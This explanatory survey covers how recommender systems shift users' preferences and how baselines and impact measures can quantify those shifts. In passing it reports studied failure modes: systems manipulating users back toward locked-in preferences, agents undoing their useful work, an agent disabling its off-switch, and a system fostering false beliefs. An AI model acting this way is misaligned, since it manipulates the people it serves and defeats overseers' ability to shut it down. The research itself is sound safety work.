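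In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, divided into 36 steps of 10 degrees. A user values an item more the closer its direction is to that of her preferences. Users in the main cohort start around 130 degrees and drift toward preferences that would increase their enjoyment of what they expect the feed to contain. The rule for this drift is adapted from an economic theory by Bernheim and others (2021), in which people partly choose what to like. Each user gives her current preferences a weight of 0.9 and her prospective preferences a weight of 0.1, so her preferences change gradually.

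The simulated user expects future slates to resemble the latest one, but with its most common items exaggerated, because the simulation cubes each item's share and rescales. If a slate has 60% of one kind and 40% of another, she expects about 77% of the first kind in future. Carroll and colleagues also made β vary around the circle, with peaks at 80 and 270 degrees. Users near those points choose more consistently and yield more engagement, which creates an incentive for a long-horizon policy to push people there. They chose this setup deliberately and note that not every real setting will have such an incentive.

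They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, using 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. The network was a two-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind today's language models. The benchmark was exact inference with full knowledge of the true dynamics, which is the best any estimator could do with the same clicks.

On the held-out histories, the network predicted users' next preferences about as well as exact inference. It also recovered their initial preferences well, though with slightly larger errors than exact inference. The counterfactual network did somewhat worse, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to the approximate starting point and the switch to a different policy.

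They then used Algorithm 1 to predict how a population would change under random slates. The forecast from 1,000 simulated histories closely resembled how 1,000 users actually changed. They present this as a test on a policy absent from the training data, but it was a fairly easy test because half of the training histories came from a policy that showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time. If each step was an independent draw, about one in nine of those histories, or roughly 400 of the 7,500 in the full training set, contained only random slates.

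The experiments also did not test the full procedure of Algorithm 2. The random recommender shows the same mix whatever the user does, so the team could predict preferences directly, without simulating choices. A personalized policy would not allow this shortcut. The recommenders they trained provide some evidence about harder cases. The estimator ranked them in the right order, but it made the unpenalized long-horizon policy look better than it was. Overrating this policy is worrying because it changed users most.

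The method still performed close to exact inference when Carroll and colleagues gave it a moderately wrong choice model, with incorrect values of β, though larger errors made it worse. The errors also worsened its predictions of clicks, which is useful because an analyst on a real platform can check click predictions but not preferences.

### Different preferences behind the same clicks

The analyst can predict clicks well and still estimate preferences badly. Suppose she thinks a reader is equally likely to be a committed sensational type or a committed dry type. On an even slate, she predicts a sensational click with probability 0.5, which is also what she would predict if she thought the reader had no preference. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as non-identifiability, in which several beliefs imply the same choices.

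More clicks help distinguish a committed reader from an indifferent one if preferences last. A committed reader's first two clicks will match 61% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent reader. But the clicks of a reader whose taste changes at random between visits would also match 50% of the time. Since the method is meant to study changing preferences, the analyst can't assume that they last.

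In the simulation, Carroll and colleagues avoided the problem by restricting the beliefs the network could output to a weighted mix of four bell-shaped curves around the circle. With this restriction, the network found good beliefs. It is unclear whether a similar restriction would work for real tastes, which have many more dimensions and no known shape.

The strength of a preference is similarly hard to estimate, because β multiplies x·u in the formula and only the product can be estimated from clicks. A reader who values sensational news at 1 and chooses with β at 1 clicks exactly like one who values it at 0.5 and chooses with β at 2. If a busy month makes the first reader more careless, and her β falls from 1 to 0.5, her sensational clicks on even slates will fall from 73% to 62%. An analyst who holds β fixed will conclude that her taste for sensational news has halved. This confusion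 could not arise with the simulated users, because their preferences all had the same strength.

Carroll and colleagues considered learning the choice model from data as well, but the standard algorithm for learning both parts requires the analyst to know how many dimensions the hidden state has and to assume that it changes linearly. They suggest trying several choice models and keeping the one that best predicts held-out clicks. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025) give some reason for caution in *Flexibility without foresight*. They found that choice models that let tastes vary between people in flexible ways improved forecasts only for people already in the sample. Platforms mostly forecast for existing users, so they may benefit from this flexibility, but a new policy also changes the conditions under which those users choose.

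Users may also click, or not click, for reasons that no formula based on enjoyment includes. One example is the users in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* who hold back to protect their tastes. In the log, someone who avoids conspiracy videos for fear of getting hooked looks the same as someone who finds them dull. The estimator would then predict little danger for her, even though she has noticed the danger herself. The 2022 simulation has no such users because everyone must pick something from every slate. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding the option of choosing nothing.

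Ashton and Franklin describe the broader problem that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to know whether it has learned more about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave differently. The economic model in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* separates the platform's estimate of a group's taste from the taste itself. Suppose a platform estimates that a viewer wants 20% science videos when she likes science as much as everything else. If it corrects its estimate and raises the share to 50%, science's share of her clicks will also rise from 20% to 50%, even though her preferences haven't changed. The logit formula can handle this case because s(x) attributes the extra clicks to the extra exposure, but only if the platform has recorded every slate, not just the clicks.

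### Slates outside the data

Forecasts are often most needed for the policies least like those in the logs. In the news example, if no past slate was more than 60% sensational, the network's figure of 30% conversion per slate is an extrapolation to slates that are 80% sensational. If the true figure were 10%, the sensational share after three slates would be 64% rather than the predicted 83%. The error grows because each simulated step builds on the one before.

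Analysts often correct for data being logged under an old policy by giving more weight to events that the new policy would produce more often. In discussing a method used at YouTube, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that no reweighting can recover an outcome that was never observed. Reweighting fails visibly in that case, but a neural network will output a belief for any slate, even one unlike anything in its training data, with no warning that the belief is a guess.

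The serving policy can have a large effect on logged behavior. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset from the short-video app Kuaishou, which sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one. It compares the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos under both conditions. With each view capped at one full watch, people watched an average of 33.6% of a video under normal serving and 13.3% when the video was inserted at random. When the gap is averaged over content categories, about 73% of it comes from people watching the same videos for longer under normal serving, and the rest comes from a different mix of videos. Normal serving shows videos to particular people at particular moments, so a model trained only on those views would probably overestimate how much people would watch in other situations.

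Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will come from many different policies, which would cover more kinds of slates. Random insertions add further variety, but one random video in an ordinary feed provides little information about how months of unfamiliar slates would affect someone.

### Work on real logs since 2022

A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no study that ran the 2022 estimator on a real platform's logs. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) discusses one other method that learns preference changes from data (Wang and others, 2023), and says this method deals mainly with external causes, not necessarily with shifts that the recommendations produce.

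Researchers have made more progress in predicting behavior. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ranking policies on 10,000 simulated shoppers. A large Asian shopping platform had already compared the same policies in an A/B test, a randomized trial on live users. The best simulator, a small language model trained on real shopping sessions, reproduced 71% of the true difference in click rates. Two much larger general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated the difference, producing 158% and 215% of the true value. The small model without the special training produced almost no difference. Training on real behavior evidently helps a lot, but this test covered only one pair of policies, and click rates don't measure whether shoppers want different things afterwards. The paper leaves simulators that preserve evolving preferences to future work.

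Other simulators have the same limitation. *AlignUSER* (2026) uses a wider set of comparisons, 55 past A/B tests on a food platform, but the outcome is the number of pages people visited. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses Netflix data to predict how often the system will recommend particular titles after a change, and compares the predictions with experiments. That would help with a different part of the forecast, step 3 of Algorithm 1, where the simulation requires the new policy's slates.

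*SimUSER* (2025) studies how tastes change, but only in users simulated by a language model. A recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films, and they came to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The paper presents this as a sign that the simulator can replicate a known effect of exposure, and says further validation is needed. The language model may have learned the pattern from text about how people behave, so the result can't show how strongly a recommender affects real viewers.

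Suitable data are also hard to find. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures drift in Amazon reviews by comparing each person's categories, ratings and share of new items from one period to the next. Reviews don't record what the site showed people, so nobody can use them to work out how much of the drift a recommender caused. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) covers six months of recommendations and clicks from a news app in 2026, but the app overwrites each user's old preference profile, so the data don't show how the profiles changed. A platform could easily fix this by saving dated copies of the profiles with the slates. It would also need to ask some users about their preferences directly, because errors in the choice model carry over to profiles inferred from clicks.

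## Choosing the baseline for comparison

A designer who forecasts that a listener's taste for jazz will grow under a new policy has to compare that forecast with a baseline to estimate how much of the growth the policy would cause. Different baselines can give very different estimates for the same person and policy.

### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues build their baselines from safe shifts, which are preference changes that a designer has decided to trust. They reason that although nobody has a full account of which preference changes are good, a policy that keeps people close to these shifts probably won't do much damage. They treat a large departure from them as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm.

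In training, however, nobody investigates each case. The penalty applies to every departure, and no list of safe shifts is complete, so the system is also penalized for harmless and welcome changes that the designer didn't list. If a recommender had helped Daniel through his weeks of attentive listening, it would have received as large a penalty for his new love of jazz as for Finley's obsession. A longer list doesn't necessarily help, because the 2022 objective adds up the departures from two trusted courses. A user who follows one exactly still counts as departing from the other.

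Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose three ways to estimate how preferences would evolve naturally:

- Policy baseline: pick a policy you trust and simulate how preferences would move under it. They consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- State baseline: write down a rule for how preferences move from one step to the next, whatever the system shows. This works if the designer knows how they tend to evolve.
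- Fixed state: hold preferences at a recorded value, such as the initial one. This works if preferences would have changed little anyway.

Whichever baseline they choose, designers must make sure the system's actions can't affect it. A company that used "what our users like this month" as its baseline would break this rule, because its system could reduce the measured shift by changing everyone's preferences at once.

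Farquhar and colleagues tested all three baselines on the toy news site that Krueger and colleagues built, using them in path-specific training, a method that removes the incentive to influence preferences. All three slowed the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts, though a policy baseline of random recommendations did slightly better than the others. The simulator's rules were known exactly, which favors the policy baseline. On a real platform, the policy baseline's accuracy would depend on a learned model of users.

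### Initial preferences

The simplest baseline is what the user wanted at the start. The company records or estimates it once, and the system can't alter it afterwards. But Carroll and colleagues call it "very crude", because people's preferences also change without the system's influence. Suppose a twelve-year-old joins a music service to hear songs from animated films. By fifteen she would have outgrown them whatever the service recommended, yet the service would be penalized for the change and could reduce the penalty by trying to keep her tastes childish.

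*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a more serious example of this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot learns the preferences of its user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his preferences every few months might not solve the problem, because he may express the same preferences that the system has locked in.

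Initial preferences are a better baseline over a week than over three years, because preferences naturally change less in a week. A designer could use them to catch sudden shifts without treating them as the preferences a person should always have.

### Random slates

Carroll and colleagues derive their main baseline from an ideal user who could see and absorb all the available content and direct her own development, without being limited by a small, biased slate. Her preferences would then change "naturally". Nobody can collect data from such a user, so they approximate her with an ordinary user who sees random slates. The recommender then no longer chooses the items, so it can't shape what the user believes is available.

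A baseline of random slates doesn't remove every influence. The slates match the mix of content in the catalog, so if 60% of a site's stories are about celebrities, about 60% of a random slate will be too. Publishers may have written those stories because an earlier ranking policy rewarded them.

Random slates also change people's preferences, so "natural" here means only that no recommender chose the direction of the change. In the 2022 simulation, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out under random slates but drifted toward the region opposite the one the engagement-trained policies favored. Random recommendations also caused some drift on the toy news site.

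The simulation also does not show whether random slates make a better baseline than initial preferences, because the four policies trained with access to the true simulated users ranked in the same order under both.

Real users may also lose interest in a random feed. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) used a large experiment to simulate how feeds with different shares of random posts would affect the amount of toxic content shared by users with a taste for it. With 60% random posts, the effect came mainly from changes in behavior other than overall engagement. Once at least 80% of posts were random, the effect was large and came mainly from changes in engagement. A fully random baseline may therefore partly describe people who have stopped using the app.

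A chronological feed is closer to something people would read. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's personalized "For You" feed with its "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The audit measures how much more often the personalized feed shows a given type of content. This is a difference in exposure, so an analyst would still have to simulate how each feed changes preferences. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) shows how to model the slates as random draws from followed accounts, in proportion to how much each account posts, with no extra weight for the user's old favorites.

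### No system at all

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues defined influence by comparing a policy with one that always does nothing. The policy influences a person if it changes how likely her preferences are to develop in different ways. This definition matches the everyday question of what an app has done to someone, but they acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice.

For a feed, doing nothing might mean a blank screen, and the user would then open another app. If that app's feed would have changed her preferences in the same way, the comparison shows no induced shift, however harmful both feeds are. Doing nothing can also be unsafe. A chatbot that stops answering someone in distress may do harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway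 will probably crash. They suggest that experts could design a safe default policy instead, though this takes time and isn't always feasible.

Researchers can sometimes observe a baseline directly by studying people who go without the system. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study in which people went without Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. But leaving Facebook also cuts people off from events, groups and messages from friends, so researchers can't tell from this result how much of the difference came from the ranking policy. This baseline is more useful for judging a whole product than for choosing between two versions of its feed.

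### A known rule, or a human being

Assuming a rule for how preferences change naturally takes less work than simulating the change. Farquhar and colleagues assumed in their test that each reader's preference for their favorite topic would grow slightly at every step. A music service might instead use research on how tastes change with age.

The rule could be wrong, as could either of the simple rules about repeated songs. If the company fits the rule to its own logs, it will also count the platform's past influence as natural change.

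Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting. It may be minimal intervention in some settings, but in education they suggest comparing a system's effect on students with that of a human tutor. This allows for the change that teaching is supposed to produce, but it also builds the tutor's faults into the standard. If the human tutor steers girls away from physics, software that does the same will show no induced shift. The designer must also decide how many hours to compare, since a person might teach for one hour a week while the software is available all day.

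### Interference and offsetting

Research on side effects met these problems before recommender research did. There, a designer subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward for the task:

reward = task reward − λ × distance(current state, baseline state)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested three baselines in small grid worlds. They measured distance from the baseline in several ways, including one based on which states the agent could still reach.

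The starting-state baseline is the world as the agent found it, and using it can lead the agent to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test, the agent had to walk to a goal past a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly, so under two of the three distance measures the agent learned to take it off the belt. That agent scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behavior, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

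If the baseline is the user's initial preferences, a system can end up undoing a change of mind the user reached alone. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a system learns Bob's preferences while he believes in conspiracy theories. If he later stops believing in them on his own, and the system still maximizes reward according to his initial preferences, it will show him conspiracy content until he believes again.

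The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. But this baseline can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own useful work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With several of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

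Suppose an AI reading tutor is rewarded when a student passes a test, and penalized for as long as her preferences differ from what they would have been without the tutor. The student comes to love reading because of the tutor. Every week that she goes on enjoying books adds to the penalty, so once the tutor has its reward, it has an incentive to assign dull books until the enjoyment fades.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes that incentive by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The tutor is penalized once, in the week the student's taste changes, and gains nothing by reversing the change later. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline avoided both faults in their tests. To catch delayed effects, they also simulated what would follow from each action if the agent then did nothing.

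But it is sometimes desirable for an agent to undo its effects. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the open door, so the agent has no incentive to close it. Similarly, a music service might play weeks of sad songs because a user asked for a breakup playlist. If she would stay gloomy without further action from the service, it has no incentive to help restore her earlier tastes.

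Whether the system should undo a change depends on whether the change was the purpose of the task, like the love of reading, or a by-product, like the open door. Krakovna suggested using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the intended result lasts. The tutor would then receive a reward every week that the student still enjoyed books. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward may be large enough to outweigh harmful side effects, and that it gives the agent an incentive to avoid being shut down. When the intended result is a change in someone's preferences, it would also reward the system for maintaining a preference that the person would otherwise have lost.

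### Users whom the platform has already shaped

The choice of starting date can matter as much as the choice of baseline. Suppose Dana's interest in politics was 10 out of 100 in January and had reached 50 by July. The company is considering a new policy that it expects to keep her at 50 until December. Some invented forecasts show how much the answer can vary:

| Baseline | Her interest in December under the baseline | Induced shift |
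|---|---|---|
| Her January preferences | 10 | 40 |
| Random slates since January | 15 | 35 |
| Her July preferences | 50 | 0 |
| Random slates since July | 40 | 10 |

Suppose a platform shifted Dana's preferences by 25 points in the spring, and its next policy would shift them by another 10. The company should use the 10-point shift to decide what to launch next, because no policy can change what Dana saw in the spring. An auditor needs the 35-point total to judge the platform's overall effect on her. A company that measures only from each launch could exceed any sensible limit over several launches. If it allows each policy a shift of 10 points, five policies in a row could move her by 50.

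Putting the January baseline into training has the opposite problem, because the system would have an incentive to push Dana back toward 15 even though she is glad of the change. The company should ask her before trying to reverse it. The company can still keep the January estimate for audits and set a limit on the total shift since January.

If the logs start too late to show a user's initial preferences, the company could compare her with new users, who have had less exposure to its feed. But new users may differ from her in age and interests, and other platforms have shaped their preferences too.

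A chronological feed doesn't solve the problem either, because the platform may have suggested many of the accounts a user follows. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* has no direct data on follows, so it treats a user as following any account she engaged with in the previous period. Earlier ranking may have influenced that engagement. According to the X audit, what someone clicks in one feed may also change what the platform shows her in the other.

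### Harmful trends and systems meant to change people

Some people's preferences would become more harmful even without a recommender. Suppose a man's interest in gambling would grow every month without one. Measured against that baseline, a policy that slows the growth by showing him fewer betting videos induces a shift, while a policy that lets it continue at its natural rate induces none. Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline of no intervention is suitable for limiting manipulation but not for cases where the existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

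If the man told the service in January that he wanted to gamble less, the designer can count movement toward that goal as a safe shift. If he said nothing, the company has to judge for itself whether that shift is safe, and it should be open about doing so.

Teaching tools and therapy chatbots raise the same issue more directly because people use them to change themselves. Penalizing every change that wouldn't have happened without the tool would discourage it from helping them do so. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 standard of unambiguous desirability uses inaction as its baseline but still allows some influence. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so a system may encourage either career. For someone whose possible selves disagree, as Dana's do, the standard may permit only inaction.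 A tutor's designer can instead list the changes that the student or her parents agreed to and penalize all others.

### A guide for three products

- For a news feed, start with newest-first posts from the accounts each person followed before the new policy launched. Random slates are a useful second check because they don't depend on whom she follows. A feed without profiling can also serve as one arm of an experiment. Don't count topics that she searched for herself as unwanted shifts.
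- For a music service, use what people play from search and their own libraries when recommendations are off. Random songs would drive many listeners away, and initial tastes soon go out of date. Exempt any genre that a listener has asked to explore.
- For a tutor, use a good human teacher giving the same course for the same number of hours. Exempt the interests the course is meant to build, and compare everything else, such as how much the student wants to keep using the app, with her preferences before the first lesson.

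## Measuring how far preferences have moved from the baseline

Once a designer has chosen a baseline, she needs a number for how far a policy moves people away from it. Researchers who study side effects call this number an impact measure, which combines a baseline with a measure of deviation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested penalizing a robot for changing its environment, or giving it a limited "budget" of impact, so that it would move a box across a room without disturbing much else. Carroll and colleagues started from a similar question in 2022, but they wanted to protect a person's mind from side effects.

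### The 2022 distance

Carroll and colleagues value each item a user chooses twice, once by her current preferences uₜ and once by the preferences vₜ she would have had under a safe shift. They subtract the second value from the first and add up the differences:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

Here xₜ is the item she chose at step t, and E averages over what might happen. If a sensational story is worth 1 to a reader now and would have been worth 0.2 to her under the baseline, choosing it adds 0.8. By this measure, a policy stays close to the safe shift if people would still have valued what they chose under it had their preferences developed safely.

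D is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because a distance is never negative and is zero only between identical things. Suppose the first feature of an item stands for short videos and the second for long articles. A user picks a short video, (1, 0). Her current preferences are (1, 0), but under the baseline they would have been (1, 5). The video is worth 1 to her under both sets of preferences, so D is zero, even though the feed has left her with no interest in long articles. D depends only on the items she chooses, and she can't choose long articles if the feed has stopped showing them.

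All preferences had the same strength in the 2022 simulation, so that exact case could not arise there, but a similar one could. If a user's preferences point to 60 degrees on the circle and her baseline preferences point to −60, an item at 0 is worth 0.5 under both, so D is again zero even though the preferences are 120 degrees apart.

D can also be negative. If the baseline preferences in the video example were (2, 0), the step would contribute −1 and could cancel a real shift elsewhere in the sum. In the 2022 experiment, the total was negative for the long-horizon policy trained with a penalty. Users chose items worth 6.21 in total by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their preferences at the time, so their distance from their initial preferences was −0.93. Unchanged preferences would have given 0. The measure still clearly separated this policy from the long-horizon policy without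 a penalty, for which the same calculation gives 7.57.

### Other distances

Carroll and colleagues note that other measures could easily replace theirs. Kanwal and Tran list several. The right choice depends on how the analyst represents preferences.

If preferences are lists of numbers, the shift can be measured as the straight-line distance between the lists or as the sum of the absolute differences. Both give 5 for the user who stopped loving long articles. But both depend on how strong each preference is, and we can't tell from clicks how much of a person's behavior reflects strong preferences and how much reflects choosing consistently.

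Comparing predicted choices in a fixed test situation avoids this problem, because the prediction uses only the product of strength and consistency. For a test slate that is half short videos and half long articles, the choice model with β at 1 predicts that the user will pick a long article 27% of the time, compared with 98% under her baseline preferences. The designer fixes the test slate in advance, so the comparison can detect the shift even if the feed never includes an article. The slate should also include the option to close the app, because if a user came to value every item one point more, her predicted picks among the items would stay the same, although she might spend far longer on the app.

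When preferences take the form of shares or probabilities, two standard measures are the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance. For distributions P and Q with midpoint M, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of probability moved times the distance it moves.

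They can disagree about which policy is worse. In this invented case, the percentages are a viewer's predicted picks from a test slate with equal numbers of long, medium and short videos, and neighboring lengths are one step apart:

| | Long | Medium | Short | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
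| Policy B | 35% | 20% | 45% | 0.06 | 0.50 |

Policy A moves 40% of her picks by one step, and policy B moves 25% of them by two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is larger for A because it treats the three lengths as unrelated labels. The Wasserstein distance is larger for B because it counts how far the picks moved. The Wasserstein distance therefore suits political slant or video length better than musical genres, which have no natural order. However, it depends on the spacing the designer chooses between categories. If medium videos are set 1.8 steps from long ones and only 0.2 from short ones, A's distance rises to 0.72, above B's 0.5, and A again ranks as the worse policy.

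### Measuring lost options

Side-effects researchers also measure what a change makes impossible. Krakovna and colleagues define how reachable a state y is from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π, and γ is a discount factor. A state is fully reachable, with a value of 1, if the agent is already there, and has a value of 0 if the agent can never get there.

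The obvious measure of deviation is then 1 − R(current; baseline), or how hard it is to return to the baseline from the current state. But this measure gives every irreversible change the maximum value of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way and couldn't fully undo either of the available pushes. Both received the same penalty, so the agent took the shorter route and jammed the box permanently into a corner.

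Relative reachability solves this by averaging the loss of access over all states s:

d = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

A box in a corner puts more states out of reach than a box pushed aside, so the agent pushed it aside.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals alongside its task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward it could collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing:

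penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Dividing by the last sum stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. In the experiments, the agent penalized only for losses did disable the switch, while the agent with the full penalty behaved well in all five test environments.

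### What these measures would mean for a person

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) point out that both measures describe the agent's own options. To use them here, a designer would have to measure the user's options instead.

A reachability measure treats each possible set of preferences as a state and scores how hard it would be for a person to return to her earlier one. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per week, a music fan whose new enthusiasm would fade after four weeks away from the app scores 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. A gambler who would need a year scores above 0.99. That order seems right, but a reader who learns that her favorite columnist invented his sources scores 1, slightly more than the gambler, because she can never go back to enjoying him innocently.

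Relative reachability gives her change a smaller penalty because she can still reach nearly every other set of preferences, while a craving for gambling puts many of them out of reach. But the average covers all possible preferences, including many that nobody would want. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. Applying this to preferences requires deciding which ones are worth keeping within reach.

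More seriously, the formula assumes that people take the best possible route back. Someone whom a feed has drawn into conspiracy theories could in principle stop watching tomorrow, but she no longer wants to, so a score based on the best route would make the shift look much less serious than it is. Replacing that route with a model of how people actually behave would improve the score for a gambler who keeps relapsing, but the model would still assume that he is trying to stop.

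Attainable utility asks whether the person can still achieve a range of goals. Suppose Dana's chances look like this, with and without the feed that drew her into politics:

| Goal | Without the feed | With the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Finish an evening course | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Keep up with her friends | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Change a town council decision | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Save for a house | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.9, and dividing by the total without the feed gives a penalty of 0.38. Nearly half of that penalty comes from a gain, Dana's new influence over the council. Turner and colleagues count gains so that an agent won't resist being shut down, but that is no reason to penalize Dana's gain. Counting only losses gives a penalty of 0.21 and is usually the better choice for people.

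However, attainable utility doesn't measure preferences. If the feed also changed Dana's favorite music from folk to jazz, none of these chances would change. If she lost three hours of sleep a night because of the feed, most of them would fall, even if her tastes stayed the same. A designer therefore needs to measure both a user's options and how far the user's preferences have moved.

Recent work on options does concern people. Heitzig and Potham propose an objective for AI systems based on people's ability to achieve many possible goals. It builds on the same approach as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which avoids learning people's actual goals because these change and are hard to identify. For each goal, they take the discounted probability C that the person will reach it if she pursues it, allowing for her mistakes. They call this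 a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. Her power is then

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where ζ, which is greater than 1, favors goals she can reach reliably. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of eight goals has a power of 3 bits.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to coding assistants, training them to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the person, without inferring that person's goal. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the Q-values in attainable utility preservation with scores that can come from any set of overseers. They tested this on coding tasks and text games, not on changes in users.

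Measures of this kind can miss when one option replaces another. Krakovna and colleagues gave an early example using empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next. If the agent replaces a sushi dish with a vase, its empowerment may stay the same. Heitzig and Potham require their measure to count only how many goals a person can reach and how reliably, regardless of which goals they are. So if a feed took away someone's ability to finish a novel but made her able to win online arguments just as reliably, her score wouldn't change.

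They also acknowledge that their system might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make it harder for people to reach their goals. They suggest penalizing the gap between people's beliefs about others' behavior and the predictions of the system's own model. Their results so far come from proofs and toy situations, and they say the approach needs independent attempts to break it.

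### Where the comparison with a room breaks down

Penalizing impact makes sense in a house because, as Lindner and colleagues explain, people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves. This reasoning applies less well to preferences, since a child's are still forming and a gambler may wish his were different. Lindner and colleagues argue that impact can be neutral or good, so a measure of deviation still needs some notion of value to give satisfactory results. The measures also don't depend on whether the person consented to the change.

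Krakovna and colleagues point out that an impact penalty is more flexible than a ban because it can still allow good irreversible changes when the reward is large enough. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, while the small gain from a shortcut doesn't justify breaking a vase. This works for a reading tutor if its reward reflects how well the child reads, but it works badly for a feed rewarded for clicks, because the preference shifts whose reward outweighs the penalty will be the ones that produce the most clicks.

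Turner and colleagues answer the demand for a notion of value with a stronger argument, that a designer doesn't need to know the right goal because an action that damages one goal often damages many others. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every plan that needs a clean floor. In their experiments, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. The argument also applies when people lose sleep, money or concentration, since these losses interfere with almost any goal. It is much weaker for a change from moderate to extreme politics, which may leave a person just as able to get what she wants.

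People also react to being measured. Kanwal and Tran treat asking people about their preferences as an intervention. A survey about how much politics Dana reads might prompt her to read less. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the comparison group the same questions at the same times, although a policy could still change how people respond to the questions.

A person can also be very sensitive to small events. One chance video might start somebody on a career. Lindner and colleagues warn that in chaotic environments almost any action leads to a very different future, so a penalty either stops the agent from acting or becomes too weak to prevent harm. Two simulated runs of the same user under the same baseline policy may therefore end far apart. A designer can measure that gap and subtract it from the shift seen under a new policy before attributing the rest to that policy.

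### People whom the average hides

Averaging removes much of this noise, but it can also hide harmful shifts. Kanwal and Tran's formula compares a person's expected preferences under the new policy with her expected preferences under the baseline. If she is equally likely to move 20 points to the left or 20 to the right, her expected position doesn't change, and the formula gives zero. Averaging over users before comparing can cause the same problem, since a policy that splits them into two camps may leave the average unchanged. To avoid this, a company can compare whole distributions, or measure the size of each simulated user's shift before averaging.

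An average of individual shifts can hide a few people who change greatly. Suppose policy A moves each of 1,000 users by 2 points, while policy B moves 20 of them by 100 points and the rest not at all. The average is 2 in both cases. The 95th percentile is also misleading, since it is 2 for A but 0 for B. The average among the most affected 1% is 2 for A and 100 for B. The 2022 paper's tables give averages over 1,000 simulated histories, but Carroll and colleagues also plotted the spread of preferences across the whole group, which would help reveal a case like B.

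Heitzig and Potham build a concern for the worst off into the way they add people up:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

With ξ at 1, P is 2 when two people each have 3 bits of power. If one falls to 1 bit and the other rises to 5, their total power stays at 6 bits, but P falls to 0.91. A larger ξ gives more protection to the person with the fewest options. The same approach could make one large preference shift count for more than many small ones.

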